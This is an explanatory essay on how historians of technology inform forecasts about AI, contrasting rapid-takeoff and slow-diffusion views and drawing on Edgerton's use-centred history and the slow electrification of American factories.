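# What the history of technology can tell us about the future of AI

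## What historians of technology bring to forecasts about AI

Historians of technology study how people have invented, adopted, used and abandoned tools and techniques. Economists, computer scientists and professional forecasters have used their findings to estimate how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will change work, wealth and political power. Some expect AI to remake society within years, while others expect this to take decades, because steam power, electricity and the computer each did.

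Two publications from April 2025 set out opposing views. *AI 2027*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, leading before the end of 2027 to superintelligence (ability beyond the best humans at nearly every intellectual task). *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts the large economic and social effects decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. *Lab vs. Life*, a comparison of the two from Second Thoughts, traces the disagreement to where progress happens. In the 2027 scenario, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect each advance to depend on what people learn from using the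 last one, so slow adoption also slows research.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would do serious harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. But if Kokotajlo and colleagues are closer to the truth, a government that waits for the usual slow signs of change will have run out of time to prepare.

### The terms of the dispute

Invention is the first working version of a thing, innovation is its first practical or commercial use, and diffusion is its spread among users. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars discuss recent work, gives an example from law. A company that trains a new language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text) has made an invention, and a company that builds a legal research tool on that model has made an innovation. Diffusion is the slow process of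 getting law firms to work with the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish adoption, in which a person or firm chooses to use a product, from diffusion, the wider social process that includes the new procedures, job descriptions and laws that make the product worth having.

Claims about how quickly a technology spread depend on which events are chosen as the start and end. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early program that learned by adjusting the links between simulated neurons, in the late 1950s. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Neural networks took more than sixty years to reach a mass public if we count from the perceptron, but the technology is only four years old if we count from ChatGPT. Both starting points are defensible. Likewise, a forecaster can learn little from the claim that electricity took forty years without knowing which events mark the beginning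 and end of that period.

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), economists who study generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), place the light bulb, by contrast, among inventions that raise productivity growth only while they are spreading. Once every room has a bulb, output per hour stays at its new, higher level but grows no faster than before. But people kept finding new uses for electricity, from factory motors to refrigerators and radio. Much of the case for slow change rests on this difference, because a technology used across the economy needs many other things to change around it before it raises productivity.

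The remaining terms come from the study of forecasting. Suppose a couple wants a new kitchen. They list the steps, add up the days and arrive at four weeks. This is the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case itself. They could instead ask ten neighbours who have replaced a kitchen and learn that most of them needed about ten weeks. This is the outside view, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster chooses as similar enough to forecast from. The outside view accounts for problems the couple's list leaves out, such as a late delivery or an absent plumber. It goes wrong when the case differs from the reference class in a way that matters. If the neighbours all live in Victorian houses with lead pipes and the couple has a new flat, ten weeks is a poor estimate.

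Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on the outside view, comparing AI with technologies such as electricity and the internet, while the 2027 scenario is mostly an inside view of how AI research might go. But forecasters who expect enormous change often appeal to history too, using different cases. For example, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that AI will outdo the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions combined.

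### Who is speaking

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel, one of Altman's critics, quoted Altman's remark in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Don’t Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI* (2023) and added that Altman has a considerable stake in people believing it. Vinsel argues that the early stories people tell about a new technology are almost always wrong. He applies this both to enthusiasts and to those who warn that AI threatens humanity, because he thinks both have lost sight of what businesses could reliably do with the tools of the day. He also cites the futurist Roy Amara's maxim that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. On its own, a poor record of prediction is a reason for wide uncertainty, and it would also count against a confident forecast of slow change. Amara's maxim does suggest that change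 will be slower than predicted, but only in the early years.

David Edgerton of King's College London, the author of *The Shock of the Old* (2006), is the historian whom AI sceptics cite most readily. In December 2017 he appeared before the House of Lords committee on AI, which had been hearing about a "fourth industrial revolution" centred on AI. According to the transcript published by the UK Parliament, he pointed out that the American historical sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes had announced a fourth industrial revolution in 1948, based on atomic energy and supersonic transport, and had later decided that it began in 1935 and that a fifth was under way. He then read out a 1963 speech in which the Labour politician Harold Wilson said that computers already surpassed any human being in memory and judgment and that machine tools could reproduce themselves unaided. Edgerton advised treating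 most such talk as "reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago" unless there was evidence to the contrary.

That last condition makes his position a presumption that evidence about AI itself could overturn. He was also speaking five years before ChatGPT, and the roboticist Peter McOwan, who appeared beside him, told the committee that the AI of the day only found patterns in data. Other parts of his testimony depend less on the date. He said that inventors produce far more techniques than anyone can use, so societies must reject most of them, and that the public has every right to do so. Computer Weekly's *Fourth industrial revolution AI scepticism rife at Lords committee* reported his warning that Britain had once over-invested in supersonic flight and atomic energy, and had trained scientists and engineers for jobs that did not exist.

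Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, a French historian of energy and the environment, credits Edgerton with showing him how much of the modern world runs on old technologies. But he told Cambise, François-Mansuy and colleagues, in *Beyond “Transitionism”* (2026), that he does not regard history as a source of lessons, and he objected in particular to his own colleagues who searched past changes of fuel for advice on the next one. He does think historians know a good deal about the future of energy, because the quantities of materials that people use have grown so steadily. He makes no such claim for technology in general, whose history, he said, does sometimes show major shifts. He considers his discipline's preoccupation with novelty useless for understanding climate change, but allowed that it might suit a subject like AI.

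Historians of computing know the machines better, but their views are no more uniform. Thomas Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2025) identifies disappointment as the main theme of AI's long history before the present boom. But his earlier column in the same journal, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), rejects the usual account that the field collapsed in the 1970s. It adds that researchers in computer graphics, databases and scientific computation also made over-optimistic predictions in those years, which their fields eventually met and surpassed. Jon Agar has re-examined the 1973 Lighthill report, a critical British review of AI research. According to Haigh's summary, Agar shows that AI researchers had blurred categories in a way that let them turn narrow results into vast promises but also left them open to attack.

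The best-known evidence of delay comes from the economic historians Paul David and Warren Devine, who studied how American factories adopted electric motors over several decades. Their work has entered the AI debate mostly through economists and through computer scientists such as Narayanan and Kapoor. Historians have given AI sustained scholarly attention only in recent years, according to *An introduction to the history of AI* (2023). The historian Dunlavy (2025) has asked why historians of technology are less prominent than expected in discussions of what generative AI means for historical research.

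Some writers who draw on the history of technology expect a great deal from AI. Niall Kishtainy, writing for the IMF (2025), judges that AI is probably a general-purpose technology and, because it offers new ways of coming up with ideas, also a new method of invention. He thinks the world may well be living through a fourth industrial revolution as momentous as the earlier ones. Edgerton ridiculed that phrase and a claim very close to Kishtainy's. David Gray Widder and Mar Hicks, in an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, side with Edgerton. They argue that promoters of railways, cars, electricity and computers also presented their products as inevitable so that others would build the infrastructure to suit them. But these are awkward examples for a sceptic, because all four did become infrastructure.

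### The continuity argument

The following argument for expecting AI to change the world gradually combines ideas from the people discussed above. Few of them would agree with all of it, and Fressoz might reject the exercise altogether.

1. Important technologies spread slowly. Before they pay off, users need new buildings, skills, rules and routines, as factory owners did with electric power.
2. Old technologies persist. People go on using them, sometimes in growing quantities, long after a supposed replacement arrives.
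3. Apparent breakthroughs are gradual. An invention that looks sudden rests on a long accumulation of earlier work, which is why several people often arrive at it at about the same time.
4. Promises about machine intelligence have repeatedly failed. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, gave machines much less than 25 years to become capable of every human function in organisations.
5. Large jumps are rare. Measures of what a technology can do seldom leap many years ahead of their earlier trend.
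6. AI belongs with these cases.

Therefore, people should expect AI to bring gradual change.

The following sections test each premise against cases that support it and cases that fit it badly. The premises are of different kinds, and a critic can accept several of them and still reject the conclusion. The claims that technologies spread slowly and that old tools persist are about use. The claims that invention is gradual and that jumps are rare are about technical progress, and the evidence on jumps comes mainly from forecasters who collect performance data. The failed promises are evidence about AI researchers, who have been bad at predicting when they would succeed. That is a good reason to discount the next date they offer, but it does not by itself give a better one.

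"Gradual" can also mean two things: that a change contains no sudden jump, or that it takes a long time. The spread of early computers in the United States shows the difference. The Royal Society's *Science in the Age of AI* (2023) reproduces figures compiled by the historian Nathan Ensmenger, which put the number of digital computers in operation there at 243 in 1955, 5,400 in 1960, 25,000 in 1965 and 75,000 in 1970. Annual growth fell from about 86 per cent in the first five years to 36 per cent in the next five and 25 per cent in the last, with no late surge, yet the total still grew three-hundredfold in fifteen years. Even so, with 75,000 machines in a country of some 200 million people, most workplaces in 1970 had no computer. AI progress could likewise be fast without any jumps, and its growth curve could be steep while most people do not yet feel its effects.

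These generalisations apply to AI only if AI belongs with the earlier technologies they describe, such as steam engines and computers, and even a flawless history of electrification cannot establish that it does. The Royal Society's review of AI in scientific research shows how hard it is to make the comparison carefully. It adopts Agar's definition of a technology as a "designed, material means to an end" that works between scales, as a bicycle does with distance and a refrigerator with temperature, and then considers which scale AI works on. Some scholars have answered that AI magnifies knowledge as a lens magnifies objects. The review finds this answer unsatisfactory because people keep changing what counts as knowledge, and it warns against superficial equivalences between AI and, for example, the microscope. It concludes that the history of digital computing is a better comparison, because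 AI has always depended on large-scale computing infrastructure.

Forecasters who expect rapid change have another objection to the classification. They can grant that factories took decades to use electric motors well, and offices decades to use computers well, but argue that AI systems, unlike motors, may come to do the research that improves them. If so, the delays that historians have documented may apply to AI's customers and hardly at all to its developers. Defenders of continuity answer that research also depends on the outside world, because experiments take time and developers learn what their systems do badly largely from the people who try to use them.

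## Judging technologies by use rather than novelty

The claim that old technologies persist owes most to David Edgerton, who reached it by criticizing other historians. In *From innovation to use*, Edgerton (1999) set out ten theses on how historians write about technology. He argued that most of those writing in English studied innovation and mistook it for technology as a whole. They asked who had made a thing first and soon lost interest. In a Spanish version of the article, *De la innovación al uso*, Edgerton (2002) notes that a well-known book by the sociologist Wiebe Bijker follows the bicycle only to 1890 and the early plastic Bakelite only to 1920. He adds that English has special words for a technology's creation and spread, but none for its ordinary use or decline.

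Edgerton instead proposed use-centred history, which judges technologies by their use, whenever they were invented. Women have a larger place in this history, because they received only 1.4 per cent of American patents in ten sampled years between 1905 and 1921 but used a great many of the machines. Spain, Greece and Argentina also matter far more in a history of use than in a history of innovation. In *Creole technologies and global histories*, Edgerton quotes the Uruguayan writer Eduardo Galeano's remark that the goddess Technology does not speak Spanish, and blames such ideas on the habit of equating technology with invention. In the paperback of *The Shock of the Old*, Edgerton (2008) writes that technologies "also disappear and reappear", and that people have always worked with old and new things side by side, such as hammers and electric drills.

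### Why a timeline of inventions misleads

Edgerton quotes the publicity for a history of the media, which dates the introduction of the fax to 1847 and the patent on the idea of television to 1884. Readers can't learn from these dates when faxes changed office work or when families began to spend their evenings watching television. Histories put the steam engine around 1800, but according to Edgerton it was more important in 1900, both in absolute terms and relative to other sources of power, even in England. Since the 1960s the world's factories have made more bicycles than cars, although the car seems to have replaced the bicycle, a Victorian invention. Technologies also come into wide use at different times in different countries. American households in the 1920s already had electrical appliances in numbers that English households did not reach until the 1950s.

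A technology adds most to economic growth while it is spreading fastest, usually long after it is first sold. Suppose a machine cuts a firm's costs by 10 per cent, and all firms are the same size. Ten years after its invention, 1 per cent of firms have the machine, and the saving across the economy is 0.1 per cent. After thirty years 20 per cent have it (a saving of 2 per cent), after forty years 60 per cent (6 per cent) and after sixty years 90 per cent (9 per cent). The saving grows by four percentage points in the fourth decade, but by only three in the next twenty years. So the machine adds most to growth about thirty-five years after its invention, and its total benefit is largest at least twenty-five years after that. Edgerton's example is American electrification, which had its greatest effect on industrial productivity in the 1920s rather than the 1880s.

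### The gain over the best alternative

Counting users dates a technology better than counting patents does, but Edgerton does not accept it as a measure of importance. His seventh thesis is that a technology's economic importance is the difference between it and the alternatives. He writes that only a fool would say bureaucracies depend on staplers, because there are many other ways to hold sheets of paper together. People generally choose the best tool available, so one that is only slightly better than the alternatives can be in every office and still matter little economically.

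Roughly, the test multiplies the number of uses by the net gain per use over the best alternative. For example, if a million offices each get £100 of value a year from staplers and would get £98 from paper clips, the stapler's significance is £2 times a million, or £2 million a year. If 2,000 factories each get £50,000 of value a year from a machine tool and would get £30,000 from the next best tool, the machine tool's significance is £20,000 times 2,000, or £40 million a year. The machine tool is therefore twenty times as significant as the stapler, even though it has one five-hundredth as many users.

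Two economic historians made such calculations for railways and steam engines. Robert Fogel compared American railways with the transport people would otherwise have used, and Edgerton reports that, by this measure, the railways contributed only a few per cent of gross product in 1890. This is strong evidence against the idea that the American economy could not have grown without railways, though a few per cent of a country's annual output is still a large contribution for one invention. Nick von Tunzelmann found that steam engines brought only a modest saving during the Industrial Revolution. A widely used technology can even have a negative contribution if people would have done better with an alternative.

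The test is easy to apply to an AI tool. In a hypothetical housing association that answers 50,000 routine letters a year, a clerk needs 20 minutes to write a reply from scratch, 6 minutes with a file of standard paragraphs, and 4 minutes with a language model, including the time to check its draft. Edgerton would compare the model with the standard paragraphs, which gives a saving of 2 minutes a letter, or about 1,670 hours a year. A salesman would compare it with writing from scratch and promise a saving of 16 minutes a letter, or about 13,300 hours a year. If checking takes three minutes longer than expected, the model is slower than the standard paragraphs.

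The same tool might do more good in a smaller part of the business. Suppose the association sends 5,000 letters a year to tenants who read little English, a human translation costs £40, and a translated letter is worth £15 to the tenant. Nobody would pay for the translator, so the best alternative to the model is no translation. If the model produces a usable translation for £1, the gain is £14 a letter, or £70,000 a year. The time saved on the 50,000 routine replies, at £20 an hour, is worth only about £33,000.

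The answer depends on what we imagine taking away. The association may lose almost nothing if it replaces one language model with a rival's, but losing all language models at once could be serious. People are also bad at thinking of alternatives. Edgerton once asked engineering students what could replace satellites for long-distance communication, and they had no answer, although companies were then laying fibre-optic cable around the world. He makes a similar complaint about a newspaper article which concluded that the world would hardly function without computers. It left out the methods people used before computers and whatever else engineers would have developed in the meantime. But nobody can observe inventions that were never made, and the calculation involves more guesswork when a technology has prompted many further inventions.

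### Horses, rockets and bombers

Edgerton's most vivid examples come from the Second World War. According to a review of his book in the London Review of Books, the German army had 1.2 million horses in 1945, possibly a higher ratio of horses to men than in earlier centuries of warfare. In *Technology and Its Discontents*, an interview with strategy+business, Edgerton said that Hitler used more horses to invade Russia than Napoleon had 130 years before. The American army, the richest in the war, needed them too. In *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, the historian of science Steven Shapin writes that a single American mountain division used more than 10,000 horses and mules in Italy, and that General Patton, famous for his tanks, wished he had had many more.

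These figures count use, so by Edgerton's own test they do not show how much horses mattered. That depends on what an army would have used instead. On a mountain track the alternative was soldiers carrying the shells themselves, so a mule was worth a great deal. For a German division on a Russian road the best alternative was a lorry, if it could get one and fuel it. There, the use of horses is better evidence of a shortage of lorries than of the merits of horses.

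The V-2 was the first ballistic missile used in war. Shapin reports Edgerton's estimates that Germany spent 500 million dollars on it and that all the V-2s together had less destructive power than the Royal Air Force could deliver in one raid on a city. Concentration camp prisoners did much of the work of building it. In *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor*, Neufeld (2020), a Smithsonian curator who has written a history of the rocket, attributes at least 10,000 prisoners' deaths at one underground factory to the V-2 programme. He thinks deaths at other sites, which no one has tried to count, could add up to 10,000 more. The missile killed slightly more than 5,000 people on the Allied side.

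The London Review of Books reviewer adds that Germany could have built 24,000 fighters for the cost of the V-2. According to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, that number comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey and covers all V-weapons produced in 1944 and 1945, including the cheaper V-1 flying bomb. That many fighters equaled two thirds of a year's aircraft production. Either way, Germany was short of pilots and fuel by then and could not have flown them all. Building fighters instead would have added less air power than the number implies, though almost any other use of the money would have served the German army better.

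But the verdict on the V-2 holds only for the war. Neufeld argues that Germany's advanced weapons came too early, with too many flaws to be decisive, rather than too late, as is commonly believed. American and Soviet engineers built on the rocket after 1945, and within fifteen years both countries had missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. A historian who ranked weapons by their use in 1945 would have put the ballistic missile near the bottom. The atomic bomb raises the same problem. Edgerton argues that the 2 billion dollars spent on the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs could have bought a third more tanks or five times more artillery, which might have ended the war sooner. Whether or not he is right, his calculation leaves out how nuclear weapons have affected relations between states since 1945.

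Old technologies have lasted in peacetime as well as in war. American factories built the last B-52 bomber in 1962, and B-52s dropped 31 per cent of all American bombs in the 1991 Gulf War. India had twice as many bullock carts in 1981 as at independence in 1947, although lorries had multiplied too, and draught animals there supplied more power than all mechanised sources combined. In Ghana, whole districts of workshops rebuild imported cars and lorries with simple parts and keep them running indefinitely. Weber (2024) draws together such studies in *Beyond Innovation and Use, or Why We Must Follow Technologies through Time* and asks historians to follow technologies into maintenance and repair as well as use.

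### What Edgerton told the House of Lords

Edgerton also applied this way of thinking to AI in his evidence to the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 19 December 2017 (*Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, questions 213 to 223). He said it would be a disservice to the public to call AI the major determinant of their children's employability. People had in effect said the same about aeroplanes, space rockets and information technology, he said, and each new technique has only a small effect compared with the whole economy. He expected Brexit to matter much more for jobs. This was also a forecast, and he gave no figures for it.

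Baroness Bakewell objected that automatic cars would put all taxi and lorry drivers out of work. "If we have them", he replied, adding that he could see many arguments for buses, trains, walking and cycling. His answer reflects his seventh thesis, since a driverless car has to be better than the bus as well as the human driver. He denied that Parliament had any duty to make people embrace a future dictated from above. He also warned that if politicians treat one technique as the cause of social change, the specialists in that technique become the authorities on society.

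He also thought that Britain might use AI well without inventing it or exploiting British inventions. His article makes the same case for technology in general. Britain produced about 10 per cent of the important innovations of the twentieth century, and he knew of no evidence that it had neglected the other 90 per cent.

The passage Edgerton read from Harold Wilson's 1963 speech also contains a forecast about offices. Wilson said that technological change in America was moving faster in white-collar work than in engineering, because costings and wage sheets were much easier to programme. He ended by warning that unless man asserted control over the machines, they would assert control over him. Computers did take over payroll and costing, over several decades, and Wilson was wrong mainly about factories that could reproduce themselves. A prediction's age does not make it false, and anyone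 who had dismissed the whole speech in 1963 would have missed the office computer.

Edgerton's remark about small effects also assumes that AI is a single technique, like the space rocket. Information technology, which he put in the same list, doesn't fit that description well, because it changed how most offices work. If AI is a general-purpose technology, it should be compared with electricity or the computer.

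Others have since applied Edgerton's ideas to the debate over language models. Kaul (2026), in *The hype around AI is a trillion-dollar lie*, quotes *The Shock of the Old* on how promoters of new technologies set the agenda and on the decades that typically separate invention from maximum use. He concludes that AI will bring a "long, grinding evolution". This goes further than the evidence supports, because a technology can change a country decades before its use peaks. World coal consumption kept rising until the late 1980s, but coal had already transformed Britain by 1850.

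### What a count of users cannot show

Kaul also supplies one of the best cases against relying on use. In 1921 the New York Times reported that American farms had 17 million horses and only 246,139 tractors, about 69 horses to every tractor. Kaul uses the figures to show that cheap labour made tractors a poor bargain. Ranking sources of farm power by use would correctly have put the horse far ahead in 1921, but it would not have predicted that tractors would replace nearly all of those horses within two generations. Only remnants of animal power survive, such as the horses Amish farmers still plough with and the 3,500 teams of oxen in New England that the London Review of Books reviewer mentions.

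Edgerton never claimed that old things last for ever, and in his theses he praises the Swedish historian Svante Lindqvist for pointing out that hardly anyone studies how technologies vanish. We can date the end of the working horse only by counting horses, because the date of the first tractor doesn't show when the horses disappeared. This is a good defence of use-centred history as history, but it would have been less help to a farmer deciding in 1921 whether to breed horses. He needed to know what tractors would soon cost and be able to do.

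Use is also a lagging indicator, because it records choices that people have already made. If one household in a thousand owns a device and the number doubles every year, the share is only 3.2 per cent after five years but more than half after nine. Edgerton would reply that use often comes before invention. In his eighth thesis he cites the economist Jacob Schmookler, who found cases in which patents followed use, so that the more people used a thing, the more inventors worked on it. Edgerton gave strategy+business the example of the transistor, which came out of a laboratory that had long worked on rectifiers and semiconductors. He also said that car firms were among the biggest spenders on research in 2003 because people still wanted to buy new cars. On this view, a forecaster can learn from present use where inventors will put their effort.

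Judging a technology by its use works less well when a field with few users suddenly improves. The London Review of Books review, which appeared in early 2007, unintentionally gives two examples. The reviewer cited computers' inability to tell a hat from a chair or a shoe, as a two-year-old can, as a reminder of misplaced hype. The AI researcher Rodney Brooks, who had tried to solve the problem in 1981, was by then predicting a solution within the next fifty years. Within about ten years, programs could name everyday objects in photographs roughly as accurately as people. The reviewer also remarked that the functions of the iPhone, which Apple had just announced, had long been routine. That was true of each function, but the gain came from combining them in a device that fit in a pocket, and from software that other companies had not yet written.

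The same reviewer pointed out that Edgerton never properly explains why old technologies are so prevalent. One possibility is that inventors made the easy discoveries between 1885 and 1915 and have been refining them ever since. Another, which Edgerton does not discuss, is that long periods of small improvements alternate with bursts of change, and that a new burst was about to begin. A reviewer for American Scientist (2007) worried that Edgerton pays little attention to patents, incentives and markets, and so does not explain how anyone recognises a potentially transformative idea early enough to support it.

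Edgerton does not claim that he can pick the winners. Most inventions fail, he told strategy+business, and they fail for a reason, so the sensible first guess about any new thing is that few people will ever use it. He insisted that there are "very, very many new things under the sun" and that he celebrates rapid change. He objects to "pseudo-change" and to using talk of future technology as an excuse for doing nothing now about problems such as global warming. In his tenth thesis, he adds that futurists keep promising the same future. They have said that the railway, the steamship, radio, the aeroplane and the internet would each bring world peace, and so would battleships, bombers and the atomic bomb, which were supposedly too terrible to allow another war. The reviewer for Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine, agreed that futurism repeats itself, but objected that any futurist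 worth reading is already a historian.

The high failure rate of inventions is a strong reason to doubt a prototype that nobody has bought, but a much weaker reason to doubt language models, which have already passed the stage at which most inventions fail. A use-centred historian can study language models as she would study bicycles or bullock carts, by finding out what people use them for and how well those people would have managed without them.

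## Slow diffusion: electric power in American factories

Most arguments that important technologies spread slowly rely on one case, the adoption of electric motors in American factories between about 1880 and 1930. Devine reconstructed this history in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), using census figures, trade journals and the debates of engineering societies. Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power. In 1899 electric motors still made up less than 5 per cent of the horsepower available to drive factory machines, while steam engines made up around 80 per cent. By 1929 the motors' share was about 78 per cent.

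Manufacturers became more productive later still. Output per hour of work grew by an average of 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and 3.1 per cent a year from then until the early 1950s. At 1.3 per cent, output per hour doubles in about 54 years, and at 3.1 per cent in about 23. Devine's figures for single years put the break in the 1920s:

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
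|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 more than half of factory horsepower was electric, yet output per hour had risen by only 12 per cent in the previous ten years, and output per unit of capital (buildings, machines and inventories) had fallen. In the next ten years output per hour rose by 72 per cent. Much evidently depended on where in the factory owners put the motors, not just on whether they installed them.

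### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel turned every machine. It drove iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Belts also ran between floors through holes in the ceilings. Fire could spread through the holes, so owners often enclosed the belts in costly towers. All the shafts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Engineers of the time estimated that turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

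Early buyers of large motors put them where the engine had been and kept everything else. Devine calls this electric line shaft drive. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement turned the shafts for 1,200 looms and another did the same for 500, with current from a dam upriver. The owners no longer needed to build beside a river or haul in coal, but the building and the flow of work inside it stayed as they were. This seemed reasonable at the time because the shafts were already there, managers knew their faults, and only the power source had to change. A shoe factory in Maine drove its shafts this way until 1962.

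During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn 5,260 feet of shafting, about 120 feet per motor, in perhaps 40 shops. With group drive, a foreman could shut down one department or run it overtime without turning the shafts in the others. Owners could put machines for related operations in the same shop and use building layouts that a single central shaft would have prevented. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut in 1897 with six wings at right angles to the main building. Manufacturers could also do without the holes in walls and floors, and many paid less for fire insurance as a result.

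Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But energy made up only about half a per cent to 3 per cent of the cost of a finished product, so even at the top of that range the savings lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

The last arrangement was unit drive, with a motor on each machine and no shafts. Engineers at first advised against it for all but the largest machines, because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, whereas the machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once. But unit drive let manufacturers place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant without doubling back. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting and could be lighter, sometimes with skylights. Overhead cranes could travel anywhere in the building. Manufacturers could expand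 a plant without rehanging shafts, and a motor failure stopped only one machine.

With electric drive, the Government Printing Office in Washington fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories with electric drive often produced 20 or 30 per cent more, or even better, with the same space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at technical meetings and are weak evidence about the average factory. But they explain why a superintendent at the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

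Unit drive still took about two more decades to become common. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926. Nobody counted how many factories used each arrangement, so Devine inferred from such debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive prevailed only after the First World War. The 78 per cent for 1929 therefore includes motors that still turned shafts.

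### The dynamo and the computer

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle economists were calling the productivity paradox. Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* replied that the same thing had happened with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. As History News Network retells his argument, people could buy light bulbs from 1879, and London and New York had power stations two years later, but an observer of business life in 1900 could have pointed to few gains from electricity. David noted that people in 1990 were about as far from the first microprocessors as that observer was from the first power stations.

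David's first reason for the delay was that the old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-driven mill makes cloth for 10 cents a yard, counting wages, cotton and coal. A new electric mill could do it for 8.5 cents, but paying for the new building and machinery adds 2.5 cents, for a total of 11. The owner of the steam mill therefore keeps it. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way, and a new steam mill would bring the total to 12.5 cents a yard, so the newcomer builds an electric one. Electric factories would then appear first in growing industries, which had to build anyway, and he named tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment.

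He also argued that the large savings came only with redesign. A manufacturer who added motors to a plant but left the old shafting in place had more capital but not much more output, which is one explanation for the falling capital figures in the table. Redesign required architects and electrical engineers who knew how to do it, and they learned one building at a time. Rival firms could copy what they worked out, so nobody earned the full return on it. In David's account, complementary changes such as new buildings, skills and ways of arranging work determined how quickly factories benefited from electric power.

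David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, reported that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year. Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital together. Growth quickened in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the gains would have been much patchier if a few brilliant firms had been responsible. David and Wright thought the price of power mattered too. Electricity rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914 to 1917, as utilities built large central stations and linked them into regional networks. But they did not think supply explained the whole delay, because replacing plants that still worked was unprofitable.

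War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to economise on labour just as they were building electrified plants that let them do it. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003), a later version of the essay, concludes that the effect of a new technology usually depends on such coincidences of timing.

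David and Wright thought the history of the dynamo could show that it was too soon to be disappointed in computers, but not that a productivity surge must come or that computers would spread in the same pattern. Computers and other office machines supplied under 2 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and over 18 per cent in 1992, so economists in the 1980s had been looking for results at an early stage. American productivity growth did quicken in the mid-1990s, but it slowed again about ten years later, whereas the surge of the 1920s began an era of fast growth that lasted into the 1970s.

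### Quick gains where power was cheap

National figures can hide what happened in particular places. In *Powering Up Productivity* (2020, revised 2024), Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues considered a simpler explanation for the delay: electricity was expensive or unavailable for most factories in 1900. They tested it by using census records of manufacturing in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940 to compare factories that could get cheap power early with otherwise similar factories that could not.

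Their design combines differences between industries with differences between counties. Industries varied in how much power they used before electrification, which the economists measured by horsepower per unit of output in 1890. Counties varied in whether a hydroelectric plant stood within 70 kilometres, the distance beyond which the advantage in electricity prices disappeared. Long-distance transmission was costly or impossible in the early years, so only factories near a dam could buy cheap power.

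Suppose that between 1890 and 1920 output per worker near a dam rises by 60 per cent in ice-making, which uses a lot of power, and by 40 per cent in tailoring, which uses little. Far from any dam, it rises by 45 per cent in ice-making and 35 per cent in tailoring. The gap between the two trades is 20 percentage points near the dam and 10 elsewhere, and Fiszbein and colleagues would attribute the extra 10 points to cheap electricity. Better railways near the dam would not explain the extra points, because they would help both trades and leave the gap unchanged. A national boom in ice-making would not explain them either, because it would widen the gap in both places.

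Some local advantage other than electricity could still mislead them if it particularly helped industries that used a lot of power. They looked for such an advantage in figures from 1880, before factories had electric power, and found no sign of one.

By 1900 a nearby hydroelectric plant had raised output per worker by about 4 per cent in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use, compared with one at the 25th. By 1920 the difference was 10 to 11 per cent, and it stayed there until 1940. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the industries that used more power also had more capital per worker, fewer skilled craftsmen, more production workers and a wider range of occupations. Manufacturers near hydroelectric plants seem to have reorganised without much delay.

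Fiszbein and colleagues could also reproduce the delayed gains. When they ignored location and compared industries that used a lot of power with others across the whole country, the gains did not appear until 1930. While only a few factories had cheap power, the national average could easily have hidden even quick gains in those factories. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that high prices and missing supply, rather than the need to reorganise, were the main barrier. They add that about 10 per cent of manufacturing patents already mentioned electricity by 1895, so inventors were not waiting for demand to appear.

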